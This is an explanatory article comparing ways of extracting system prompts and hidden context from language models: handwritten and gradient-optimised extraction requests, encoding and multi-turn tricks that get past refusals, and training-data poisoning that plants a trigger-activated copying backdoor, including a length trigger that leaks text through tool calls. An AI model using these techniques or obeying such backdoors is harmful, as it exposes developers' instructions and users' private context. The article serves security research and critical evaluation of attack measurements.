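# Extracting system prompts and hidden context from language models: data poisoning compared with handcrafted attacks

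## System prompts, hidden context and the two ways to extract them

A large language model continues text by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or piece of a word) should come next and adding it. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents built on these models usually surround the user's message with other text, much of which the user never sees. An attacker can try to extract that text by wording requests cleverly to a trained model, or by planting examples in the training data so that the model repeats its input when given a signal.

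### What the model reads

The system prompt is the set of instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation. In the apps for Anthropic's Claude models, every conversation starts with one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it gives Claude up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. On his weblog, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Simon Willison quotes a 2026 passage telling Claude that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June and restored it on July 1, events too recent for the training data.

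System prompts in commercial products have grown long. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest assign the model a persona in about 100 tokens. The most complex come from real services, are at least 4,000 tokens long, and combine a role with output formats, tool descriptions, decision logic and safety rules.

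A model's input often includes retrieved documents and stored memory as well as the system prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input. Stored memory consists of notes or earlier exchanges that the application keeps about a user. Suppose a passenger asks a rail company's ticket assistant about a refund. The software combines the developer's instructions, two retrieved paragraphs of refund policy, a stored note that the passenger holds a disability railcard, and the question, then sends them to the model as one sequence of tokens. Hidden context is everything in that sequence that the company does not mean the passenger to see.

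The model receives the system prompt and hidden context as input, so it can repeat them in its output. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) describes a service as a function that passes both the secret prompt and the user's query to the model. Some models receive the two with a marked boundary between them and others receive them simply joined together, but marking the boundary did not stop leaks in the paper's tests. According to *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026), most current defences rely on refusals learned in training, which depend on the model recognising that a request openly asks for disclosure.

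### Why the text is worth taking, and why some developers publish it

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the security organisation's list of the main risks in language-model applications, describes how a system prompt can expose credentials, internal rules, filtering criteria, and the structure of user roles and permissions. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000, and an attacker who learns these limits can look for ways around them.

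Attackers may also have a commercial motive. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent, so the prompt may be most of what sets them apart, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito point out that someone with the prompt can essentially replicate the product's behaviour. An extracted prompt can also help with further attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text in the model's input overrides the developer's instructions. Li and colleagues compared injections written with and without an extracted prompt, against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even prompts from the weakest extraction method they tried improved the success rate by 6.67%.

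OWASP nonetheless holds that nobody should treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords should be kept out of the prompt, and a bank should enforce loan limits in ordinary code so that customers cannot exceed them by talking to a chatbot. An attacker can also infer many of the rules by using the product and watching what it refuses. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of coding agents extracting system prompts from deployed models, concludes that prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology. The argument against relying on secrecy is persuasive for instructions but weaker for retrieved documents and memory. An application can fetch only what a given user may see, but it cannot leave out the text on which the answer depends.

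Some developers publish their system prompts, usually in part. Anthropic began doing so regularly in 2024, and its head of developer relations gave no reason at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt and withholds others, including those for chats with web search turned on. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic also publishes past versions for its consumer apps and regrets that it publishes nothing for Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The published prompts are useful to users, and Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, reads them as "a sort of unofficial manual" for the tools.

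xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did give a reason. One of its founders, Igor Babuschkin, wrote that the company left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do; Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces the post, which Babuschkin's account no longer shows. In February 2025 this openness had a practical effect. Users spotted a new instruction to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and xAI withdrew it, Fortune (2025) reported. After an unauthorised change to the prompt that May, xAI announced that it was publishing Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub for public review, according to IT-Online. Readers still depend on the company to keep the record complete. When xAI blamed part of a system prompt for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, Willison could not find one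 of the offending sentences in the published history.

Government purchasing gives vendors in the United States another reason to disclose system prompts. A White House executive order of July 2025 requires procurement guidance that lets vendors show they are open about ideological judgments in their models by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The resulting Office of Management and Budget memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists system-level prompts among the additional information that an agency may request. The vendor discloses them to the agency and does not have to publish them.

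### Training stages, backdoors and triggers

Extraction by poisoning begins during training, well before the system prompt or other hidden context exists. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a corpus far too large for anyone to check by hand, much of it scraped from the web. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a helpful and safe assistant, usually through methods such as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's preferences between replies. More broadly, fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often for one task. A company that adopts a finished assistant may fine-tune it again on its own data.

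Data poisoning places chosen examples in one of these datasets to change how the model later behaves. The attacks at issue here install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is often an unusual string, but a condition will also do: Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input, with no special text at all. They write the training set as

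D_train = D_clean ∪ D_poison,

with a poisoning rate of |D_poison| / |D_train|, a number far below 1. Training minimises the prediction error over both parts together. The clean examples reward ordinary replies to ordinary inputs, the poisoned ones reward the attacker's chosen reply when the trigger is present, and a model that fits both has learned to tell the two situations apart.

In an extraction backdoor, the reply the attacker chooses is a copy of the model's own input. The attacker therefore does not need to know the secret or include it in the poisoned data. The attack works only if the model also copies prompts that were not in its training data, including ones that developers write later.

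### The two attackers side by side

In handcrafted extraction, a person or an agent writes requests to a model that has already been trained. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito assume an attacker who can send about 100 queries and see the replies, but knows nothing about the model's architecture, weights or token probabilities. Many newer products show even less. Li and colleagues write the visible output as y = f(LLM(x | θ)), where x is the query, θ is the system prompt, and f is any processing the application applies to the reply before showing it. For a plain chatbot, f changes nothing. An agent that operates a phone or a browser may show only its actions, so the attacker doesn't see much of what the model wrote.

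An attacker who poisons pretraining data must control part of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes control of up to 0.1% of the tokens, or one billion in every trillion. The poisoned documents land at random positions, and the attacker has no control over post-training. The paper justifies the 0.1% limit with an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that end up in training data. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the open corpus used in the paper, so an attacker could poison a little over 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. This calculation doesn't account for how much poison a developer's filters would catch. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect extraction examples to pass most filters, but they did not test this.

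Wen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies part of the data that someone else uses to fine-tune a model. They distinguish this data provider from the model owner, who trains and deploys the model in good faith, and from the end user. A user who is the attacker, or colludes with the attacker, enters the trigger on purpose and reads the reply. If the trigger is length, an innocent user can also set off the backdoor when a conversation grows long, and the model may then send private text to the attacker through a tool call. Wen and colleagues present this attack through an innocent user as a proof of concept. It becomes less direct if the application has no tool that can send text out or requires a person to confirm each action.

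| | Handcrafted extraction | Poisoning pretraining data | Poisoning fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Queries to the finished service | A share of the pretraining corpus, at most 0.1% in the main threat model | A small number of fine-tuning examples |
| When the attacker does the work | After the application goes live | Before pretraining, perhaps long before the application exists | Before the fine-tuned model goes live |
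| Who can use the result | Anyone with access to the service and wording that works | Anyone with access who knows the trigger | The same; a length trigger can also fire on an innocent user |
| What the attacker must know | Nothing about the model's internals | A likely source of training text; not the architecture, tokenizer or chat format | The format of the data and, for a length trigger, roughly how the tokenizer counts |

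Poisoning usually still requires someone to query the model, supplying the trigger and reading the output. Its advantage is that a backdoor that survives later training is present in every application developers build on the model. However, the poisoner has little say over which companies adopt the model and cannot revise the poison once training has begun. A handcrafted attacker can choose a target from applications already in use and reword a request after each refusal.

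### Measuring how much came back

To compare the two routes, researchers need a common measure. The leakage score is

leakage score = length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and reply ÷ length of the prompt.

A common subsequence is a series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. (Researchers count tokens, but this example uses words.) An invented prompt for the rail assistant reads, "Answer only questions about rail tickets politely." The model replies, "I answer questions about tickets, and I do so politely." Five of the prompt's seven words (*answer*, *questions*, *about*, *tickets* and *politely*) appear in the same order in the reply, so the score is 5/7, or 71%. The reply "Politely, I answer questions about tickets" contains the same five words but scores 57%, because only four are in the right order. Additional words in the reply don't lower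 the score.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito call the score by its technical name, ROUGE-L recall, and count a prompt as approximately extracted if it scores at least 90%. They also apply a stricter test, which requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. Zhang, Rando and colleagues report the score itself in their pretraining experiment.

A paraphrase can reveal almost all of a prompt's meaning and still score zero. "Be courteous and discuss nothing except train fares" does this for the rail prompt, with which it shares no words. In an example from Li and colleagues, the target text instructs an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that orders the agent to *refuse* each of these steps scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a faithful rewording scored 27. Their variant of ROUGE-L also penalises added words. The leakage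 score defined above does not, so the reversed version would reach about 95% on it, because it lacks only one word of the original.

The choice of measure can change which attack looks best. In the same study, a simple attack on the chatbot scored higher than the authors' own method on ROUGE-L (19.8 against 16.5) but lower on similarity of meaning (60.9 against 75.1) and on a count of recovered keywords (20.0 against 30.9). The authors devised the keyword measure, and results on it varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the reversal is better evidence about ROUGE-L than about the merits of either attack.

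Chance overlap, by contrast, inflates the score. Suppose an ordinary passenger asks about a late train and the assistant answers, "Customers with questions about rail delays get tickets refunded." The assistant has disclosed nothing, but *questions*, *about*, *rail* and *tickets* appear in order, so the score is 57%. Long prompts and long replies share many common words in this way. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the model's score when nobody is attacking it or, for a backdoor, with a clean model's score on the same inputs.

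The score also doesn't reflect which words matter. If a 200-word prompt contains a one-word access code, a reply that reveals only the code scores 0.5%, while one that reveals everything else scores 99.5%. Sahu and colleagues, whose test prompts contain secrets of this kind, instead had a second language model judge each reply, counting fragments, paraphrases and confidential values as leaks. This method catches the access code, but it also counts a partial disclosure as a full success, so their attack success rate is not directly comparable with a rate based on the 90% threshold.

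### Repeated attempts

A model that samples its words at random gives different replies to the same input, and an attacker can simply ask again. Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore also report best-of-ten leakage, the highest leakage score among ten sampled replies to the same prompt. The effect can be large. If one attempt recovers the whole prompt with probability 0.2, and attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.8^10, about 0.11. At least one succeeds with probability

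1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

By the same reasoning, an attack that succeeds 40% of the time on a single attempt has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The two attacks therefore look nearly alike after ten attempts, even though one succeeds twice as often on a single attempt.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If a fifth of prompts leak on every attempt and the rest never leak, the average success rate is 20% whether the attacker tries once or ten times. Real attacks may fall anywhere between this case and full independence, so the single-attempt average isn't enough to calculate best-of-ten leakage. Taking the best result also increases the contribution of chance overlap, and a fair comparison gives both attacks the same number of attempts.

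The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises the successful reply. A researcher can pick the best of ten replies by comparing them with the true prompt, which an attacker doesn't have. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito instead compare the replies with one another, because the model is less likely to have invented a text that several different requests bring back. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each reply contained, based on how well the replies agreed, and took the reply with the highest estimate as the attacker's guess.

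## Handcrafted extraction tested on models with known prompts

Researchers need the true prompt to score an extraction exactly, so they give a model a prompt they chose and attack it as an outsider would. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito built an early benchmark of this kind in 2023. Before then, the evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as a Twitter user's claim to have found Bing Chat's prompt, and few of those claims could be checked. Zhang, Rando and colleagues later used the benchmark's handwritten requests as the baseline for their poisoning attack.

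### The 2023 benchmark

The prompts came from three collections. Unnatural Instructions supplied 500 task descriptions that a language model had generated from human examples. ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, supplied ordinary user requests. The researchers treated the opening message of each conversation as a secret system prompt and left out conversations longer than 256 tokens. The paper gives the number of ShareGPT test prompts as 200, but its percentages fit 500, since 72.4% of 200 is not a whole number. The third collection, 153 descriptions of roles such as food critic or Python interpreter, comes closest to real system prompts. None of the test prompts included an instruction to keep anything secret.

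Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito wrote five requests by hand. Some ask the model to repeat what it has read, and one first tells it to disregard its instructions. Others imitate a conversation in which the model has begun to answer, or has refused and the user is asking again. GPT-4 then paraphrased the five into 100 more. The researchers sent each request in a new conversation, and attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. To save money across thousands of prompts, they used only 15 requests against GPT-4, the ones that worked best on a separate set of development prompts. The original five alone recovered most of the prompts in that set.

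The researchers estimated which reply to trust from how well the replies agreed, and this estimate was reliable. For five of the six models in the main analysis, over 90% of the guesses it marked as successful were correct, whichever collection the prompt came from. For Alpaca-7B, the figure was 80%. But comparing replies can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as a sentence it always leaves out.

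The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered from each of the 11 models. A prompt counts as recovered in the first four columns of figures if its leakage score is at least 90%, and in the last column only if every sentence is recovered word for word.

| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Role descriptions | Average | Average, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 67.9 | 48.7 |
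| Vicuna 1.3, 7B | 97.8 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 94.5 | 68.0 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13B | 94.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 74.1 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 97.8 | 85.4 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 69.0 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 96.6 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 53.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 98.6 | 87.2 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-chat, 7B | 99.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-2-chat, 13B | 99.8 | 89.4 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-2-chat, 70B | 99.8 | 91.8 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 59.6 |
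| GPT-3.5 | 95.8 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 |

The two averages differ greatly for most models. Much of the gap comes from trivial differences, because a changed capital letter or space is enough to fail the stricter test. But a recovered prompt can also pass the 90% threshold when its meaning has changed. One prompt told the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The recovered version had "greater than 0.5", which gives the wrong label at exactly 0.5, but it scored 90.9% and counted as a success.

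Random sampling offered little protection against extraction. When the researchers set the models to sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one, recovery from Vicuna 33B fell by 11.8 percentage points on the ShareGPT prompts, while recovery from Llama-2-chat 70B changed by less than one point on every collection of prompts. A recovered prompt also helps identify the model behind a service. The researchers gave the recovered text to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They chose correctly for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about one in six for random guessing.

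### Requests found by optimisation

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, replaced the human author with a search. They start with a model they can run themselves and a set D of 16 practice prompts, and look for a request q that minimises

L(q) = − Σ_{p ∈ D} (1/|p|) log Pr(p | p ⊕ q),

where |p| is the number of tokens in prompt p and ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The loss is low when the model, given a prompt followed by q, is likely to answer with the prompt itself.

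The request is only 8 to 16 tokens long and usually starts out random. For each position, the gradient of the loss roughly estimates which replacement tokens would lower it. The program tries the best candidates, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats until nothing improves. The search first targets only the opening tokens of each practice prompt, then longer and longer stretches, because a model that has begun to copy a text tends to continue. It takes about two hours on one graphics processor for a model with seven billion parameters. In one test, starting from a handwritten request instead of random tokens gave slightly worse results (91.5% of prompts recovered exactly, against 99.4%).

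Hui and colleagues compared the optimised requests with the handwritten ones of Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito on five models and five sets of prompts. Averaged over the 25 combinations, the optimised requests recovered the exact prompt, with nothing added, 82% of the time, and the handwritten requests did so 8% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts any addition as a failure. Handwritten requests often return a polite opening or a copy of the request along with the prompt. PLeak removes most additions by sending several requests and keeping the longest text that two replies have in common, but the handwritten requests were scored on single replies. If additions are allowed, the averages are 90% for the optimised requests and 23% for the handwritten ones.

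Three of the five models, GPT-J, OPT and Falcon, had only been pretrained, not taught to follow instructions. On Vicuna, which its developers fine-tuned on conversations, the handwritten requests recovered 25% of prompts exactly, against 4% on the other four models. The optimised requests did slightly worse on Vicuna than on the others (72% against 85%). Optimisation therefore had the smallest advantage on Vicuna, the tested model most like a commercial assistant.

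Optimised requests also work better when the prompts used to optimise them resemble the target prompts. One set of target prompts contained instructions for classifying film reviews, with worked examples. Requests optimised on financial prompts, which also included examples, extracted 99% of this set in full, while requests optimised on prompts without examples extracted as little as 23%. Changing the model had less effect. Requests optimised on LLaMA-2 extracted between 92% and 100% of role prompts from GPT-J, OPT and Falcon.

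In a more realistic test, Hui and colleagues attacked 50 chatbots hosted on Poe whose developers had published the prompts. Four optimised requests recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, compared with 20% for the handwritten requests of 2023 and 2% for an older set that Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro had tried on GPT-3. But the optimised requests also made the model alter its output slightly, so that a filter looking for the prompt would miss it. Hui and colleagues estimate that this step added about 50 percentage points to the share of prompts recovered when extra text in the output is allowed. On that measure, the whole lead over the 2023 requests was 48 points (72% against 24%). A handwritten request could ask for the same alteration, so the Poe result provides little evidence about the value of optimisation itself.

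For these reasons, results from gradient searches and handwritten requests should not be pooled. A gradient search needs a stand-in model whose internals the attacker can read and practice prompts that resemble the target, while a handwritten request needs neither. An average of the two would not describe any real attacker, and would mostly reflect how many pretrained-only models were in the sample. The distinction also matters for the comparison with poisoning, because a backdoor that outperforms the handwritten requests of 2023 may still do worse than optimised ones.

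### Longer and more structured prompts

In the 2023 benchmark, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito found that prompt length hardly mattered. Its correlation with the share of the prompt that leaked was −0.07, so length accounted for about 0.5% of the variation. But their prompts were short. Hui and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they increased the number of worked examples in a financial prompt from one to four. Exact recovery fell with each addition.

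Some decline in exact recovery is a matter of arithmetic. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, it reproduces a 100-token prompt perfectly with probability

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90,

and a 4,000-token prompt with probability 0.999^4000 ≈ 0.02. In both cases the attacker gets about 99.9% of the tokens. A fall in exact matches on long prompts can therefore mean very little, and a fall in a similarity score is better evidence that information was lost.

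Li and colleagues measured similarity on their 150 prompts, which they installed in GPT-4o.

| Level | Approximate length in tokens | What the prompt contains | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A persona | Synthetic |
| 2 | 250 | A persona, plus either an output format or tools | Synthetic |
| 3 | 500 | A persona, format, tools and multi-step logic | Synthetic |
| 4 | 600 | Level 3 plus safety mechanisms, including reminders and decoy prompts | Synthetic |
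| 5 | 4,000 or more | All of these, often deeply nested | Commercial services |

The level 5 prompts come partly from public collections of leaked prompts, which may contain errors. Such errors don't affect the scores, because the researchers compare each extraction with the text they installed.

When the researchers tried a simple attack that asks directly for the instructions, its scores fell gradually from level 1 to level 5. They also simulated an application in which the model wrote its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, but a script passed on only the answer. Scores fell again, most of all on similarity of meaning. Both results are consistent with the earlier ones, but they don't isolate the effect of length. Each level adds new kinds of content as well as more text, and level 4 adds defences, so any of these could be responsible. The researchers tested only one attack and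 one model in this part of the study.

Their own attack, ExtraHerO, assumes that the hidden prompt has the usual parts of an agent's instructions: a role, a workflow, an output format, a list of tools and some constraints. It first recovers a rough draft, then works through the parts in turn. One language model compares each reply with the draft and notes what is missing, and another writes the next query to recover it. A third component stops the attack when replies add nothing new, or restarts it when the recovered text keeps changing in a way that suggests the target model is making it up.

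The study uses six measures of fidelity. Four of them, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, compare the extraction with the true prompt largely word by word. BLEU, for example, counts the short runs of words that both share. The fifth measure compares their overall meaning. For the sixth, a language model lists the names, technical terms, functions and constraints in the true prompt, and the score is the share of these keywords that appear in the extraction. ExtraHerO led on meaning and keywords but trailed two simple attacks on ROUGE-L and on BLEU, where it scored 5.0 out of 100 against 11.3. It mainly recovers what a prompt does and how it is organised, in different words.

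In one example, ExtraHerO was used on a warehouse stock-control bot. It recovered the bot's three functions and the rule that it should forecast demand when fewer than ten units remain. It also added duties that aren't in the real prompt, such as considering supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. A simpler attack, which asks the model to continue from the supposed first words of its prompt, returned only an empty stock report. That report scored 82.9 on similarity of meaning, almost as high as ExtraHerO's 85.2. The keyword scores were further apart (42.9 against 100), although invented duties don't lower a keyword score.

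Li and colleagues then attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. They placed queries as visible text on a web page, and the agent typed its answers into a field on the same page, so the attack still relied on an action that can carry text. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords, while competing attacks mostly recovered none. Its lowest score was for SeeAct, a browser agent with very long tool descriptions.

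The individual percentages deserve little weight, though the large gap between ExtraHerO and its rivals on most agents is unlikely to be an accident. ExtraHerO's average keyword score against the undefended chatbot is 30.9 in the main comparison, 21.5 in a test of its components and 49.9 in a test of defences, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The results for agents also list identical scores on all six measures for one rival attack against two agents, which is probably a copying error.

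A better extraction did not always give a better copy of the product. On chatbots, ExtraHerO improved on its rivals by an average of 12.5% in fidelity but only 2.3% in how closely the copied bot's answers matched the original's. The test used ten general questions that could be put to any assistant, such as what its role is. Such questions would rarely involve a detail like the warehouse bot's ten-unit rule, so the test probably understates how much an accurate extraction improves the copy.

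### What the attacks depend on

A handwritten request works only if the model follows it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito left the original LLaMA models out of their results because those models were poor at following any instructions. Alpaca-7B, an early attempt to teach one of them to follow instructions, leaked the least of the 11 models they tested.

A capable model may also follow the hidden prompt instead of the attacker's request, without refusing the request. In one failed attempt, the hidden prompt told GPT-4 to read a text and identify the speaker. GPT-4 replied that there was no text to analyse, and disclosed only 22% of the prompt. Similarly, when Li and colleagues asked the warehouse bot directly for its instructions, it offered to help with stock queries if the user supplied a product number.

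The other condition is that the model has not learned to refuse the request. Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 prompts containing confidential material and kept the 46 for which all seven models consistently refused direct requests to disclose it. They then reworded the request as a formatting or encoding task, which often got past the refusal. GPT-4.1-mini leaked at least part of 96% of the prompts under the most effective version and 7% under the least effective. These attacks still depend on the model's ability to follow instructions, because it must be able to produce the requested format. Sahu and colleagues tested this before each attack.

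A model that refuses at first may also comply later if the attacker persists. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one group of researchers raised their average attack success rate from 17.7% to 86.2% by continuing the conversation over several turns. The survey links this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user wants.

Some attackers avoid the problem by making ordinary requests instead of asking for the prompt. For example, they ask the application to introduce itself and infer its instructions from the answer. These requests are unlikely to trigger a refusal, but the attacker learns much less. Li and colleagues ran three such attacks against their chatbot, and the attacks recovered between 0.3% and 10.4% of the keywords on average.

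### Early results and newer models

The 2023 percentages show that a handful of fixed requests could recover most short prompts from that year's assistants. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the percentages are not current leak rates, and later tests give no reason to expect the same now. The direct attack in the study by Li and colleagues recovered an average of 16.5% of the keywords from GPT-4o, which is itself no longer a recent model. The finding that prompt length hardly matters is also out of date, because the prompts tested were far shorter than those in many current products.

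It is less clear how much of the change comes from better training. Li and colleagues used longer prompts, some with built-in defences, and their direct attack didn't draw on 105 requests. The results of Sahu and colleagues also call for caution, because one of their seven models, GPT-3.5, refused direct requests on all 46 prompts in the benchmark, although it had revealed 87.5% of its prompts in 2023. Sahu and colleagues had selected those 46 prompts because every model refused, and had written them to protect explicitly sensitive material, so an old model could do well on them too. Running the 2023 requests on the 2023 prompts against current models would separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompts.

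A determined attacker can still recover much of a prompt from newer models. *Just Ask* tested four frontier models whose prompts the researchers knew, using a coding agent that chooses its next approach based on what has worked so far. Telling the models not to disclose their prompts reduced extraction quality by only 6.0%. The researchers scored the extractions on similarity of meaning, so this result, like ExtraHerO's, is evidence that attackers can recover the substance of a prompt, but not necessarily its exact words.

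## Poisoning during pretraining compared with a handcrafted attack

A handcrafted attack begins after a model has been trained. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker plants text in the pretraining corpus. Because pretraining is expensive, earlier researchers had approximated this attack by fine-tuning finished models on malicious examples. Zhang, Rando and colleagues instead pretrained models from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to train them as chatbots. They compared how much these chatbots leaked with how much clean chatbots leaked under a handcrafted attack.

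### How the researchers planted the backdoor

The models follow the design of OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data and code. The researchers used OLMo's two sizes, one billion (1B) and seven billion (7B) parameters, and built 604M, 2B and 4B versions by changing the number and width of the layers. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from OLMo's corpus, about 5% of OLMo's full training run. In the poisoned versions, the attacker supplied 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million.

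The researchers trained separate models for four attacks. Three install backdoors that respond to a trigger: the extraction backdoor, a denial-of-service backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, and a jailbreak backdoor meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth needs no trigger and biases the model's comparisons of products or facts for every user.

Each poisoned document for the extraction backdoor imitates a chat in which the user asks an ordinary question followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeats the question word for word. If the question is u, with tokens u₁ to uₙ, and the trigger is t, the training loss on the assistant's reply is

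L_copy = − Σᵢ log Pr(uᵢ | u ⊕ t ⊕ u₁…uᵢ₋₁),

where ⊕ again means that one text follows the other. The whole question comes before the trigger, so a model can bring every term close to zero by copying, whatever the question is. Memorising particular questions would help only with those questions.

The poisoned chats used questions from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, while the test used the Unnatural Instructions prompts from the 2023 benchmark. Because the test prompts came from a different source, a model that repeats them has learned to copy prompts in general.

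The attacker also couldn't know how the developer would mark the turns of a conversation. The researchers therefore wrote the poison in the chat formats of five existing models, including Llama 2, Gemma and Falcon. The finished chatbots used OLMo's format, so the backdoor had to work in a format the attacker had never used. OLMo's format marks turns with reserved tokens, whereas the poison imitated such markers in plain text.

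Post-training had two stages, both on clean data. The researchers first used supervised learning to train the models on OpenAssistant conversations and on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about which of two replies is better. They included the HH-RLHF replies to make the models safer, and removed unsafe ones with an automatic filter. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

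### Which attack leaked more

The researchers gave the poisoned models a test prompt followed by the trigger. They gave clean models of the same sizes a test prompt and a handcrafted attack from the 2023 benchmark. They measured leakage as the best of ten replies, recording the highest score so far after each one.

Poisoning caused less leakage than the handcrafted attack at 604M parameters but more at larger model sizes. In their October 2024 preprint, Zhang, Rando and colleagues called poisoning "slightly less effective" at 604M and "observably more effective" above it, but the published version drops both adverbs. The paper plots the leakage percentages as curves and doesn't state them in the text, so the text supports the direction of each difference but not a particular size.

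The account is also inconsistent about whether poisoning did better at 1B. According to one sentence, it did better in models "with more than 1B parameters", which, read literally, excludes the 1B model. According to another, it did better at every size above 604M, including 1B. Poisoning did better at 2B, 4B and 7B under both descriptions.

Repeated sampling also increased extraction more in poisoned models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues don't explain why, but the trigger may produce more varied replies, which would make repeated attempts more useful. A single-reply test would then understate the danger of the backdoor. They claim in the chart's caption that poisoning extracts "asymptotically more prompts", but ten replies are too few to show where either curve levels off.

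In the preprint, the researchers suggested that the size trend arises because larger models are more inclined to pick up malicious patterns during pretraining. In the published paper, they suggested instead that larger models follow instructions better. This second explanation is incomplete, because a handcrafted attack also depends on the model following instructions, so getting better at that should help both attacks. Neither version includes a test of its explanation, and since every model trained on the same amount of text, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of how thoroughly each model was trained. For the other three attacks, the researchers found no pattern that size clearly explained.

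### What the comparison measures

The two attacks ran on different models. Four combinations of model and attack were possible, and the comparison uses two of them.

| | Trigger | Handcrafted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Compared | Not compared |
| Clean model | Not compared | Compared |

If L(model, attack) is the average leakage score, the reported difference splits into two parts:

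L(poisoned, trigger) − L(clean, handcrafted)
= [L(poisoned, trigger) − L(poisoned, handcrafted)]
+ [L(poisoned, handcrafted) − L(clean, handcrafted)].

The first bracket is the trigger's advantage over a handcrafted request on the same model. The second is the poison's effect on how a model responds to handcrafted requests. This effect could be positive, because the poison contains a very large number of chats in which the assistant repeats text, or negative, because the assistant in those chats repeats it only after the trigger.

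Suppose the trigger extracts 70% from a poisoned model and a handcrafted request extracts 50% from a clean one. If the same request would extract 65% from the poisoned model, the trigger itself accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point difference. An attacker deciding whether to poison a corpus cares about all 20 points, since the alternative is to attack a clean model. But the comparison can't show that a trigger extracts more than a request when both are used on the same model.

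A clean model given the trigger would also have been a useful control for measuring how much of the leakage score came from chance overlap.

#### A modest opponent

The paper cites the 2023 benchmark for its handcrafted attack but doesn't specify which of the benchmark's requests it used. Sampling ten replies to one request would be weaker than the benchmark's method of comparing replies to many requests, because a model that misinterprets a request may do so every time.

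The benchmark's requests recovered nearly every prompt in the same collection from the 7B version of Llama-2-chat, so a backdoor could hardly have beaten them. The advantage that Zhang, Rando and colleagues found must therefore depend partly on how poorly the handcrafted attack did on their chatbots. They didn't test optimised requests like those of Hui and colleagues, which might have done better.

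#### Lightly trained models

The researchers measured how much accuracy their models lost by training on 5% of the usual text. The table gives the clean models' average accuracy, before post-training, on eight standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

| Size | Layers | Width of each layer | Average accuracy, 5% of training | Average accuracy, fully trained OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 604M | 16 | 1,536 | 47% | – |
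| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 49% | 56% |
| 2B | 20 | 2,560 | 50% | – |
| 4B | 26 | 3,072 | 50% | – |
| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 51% | 63% |

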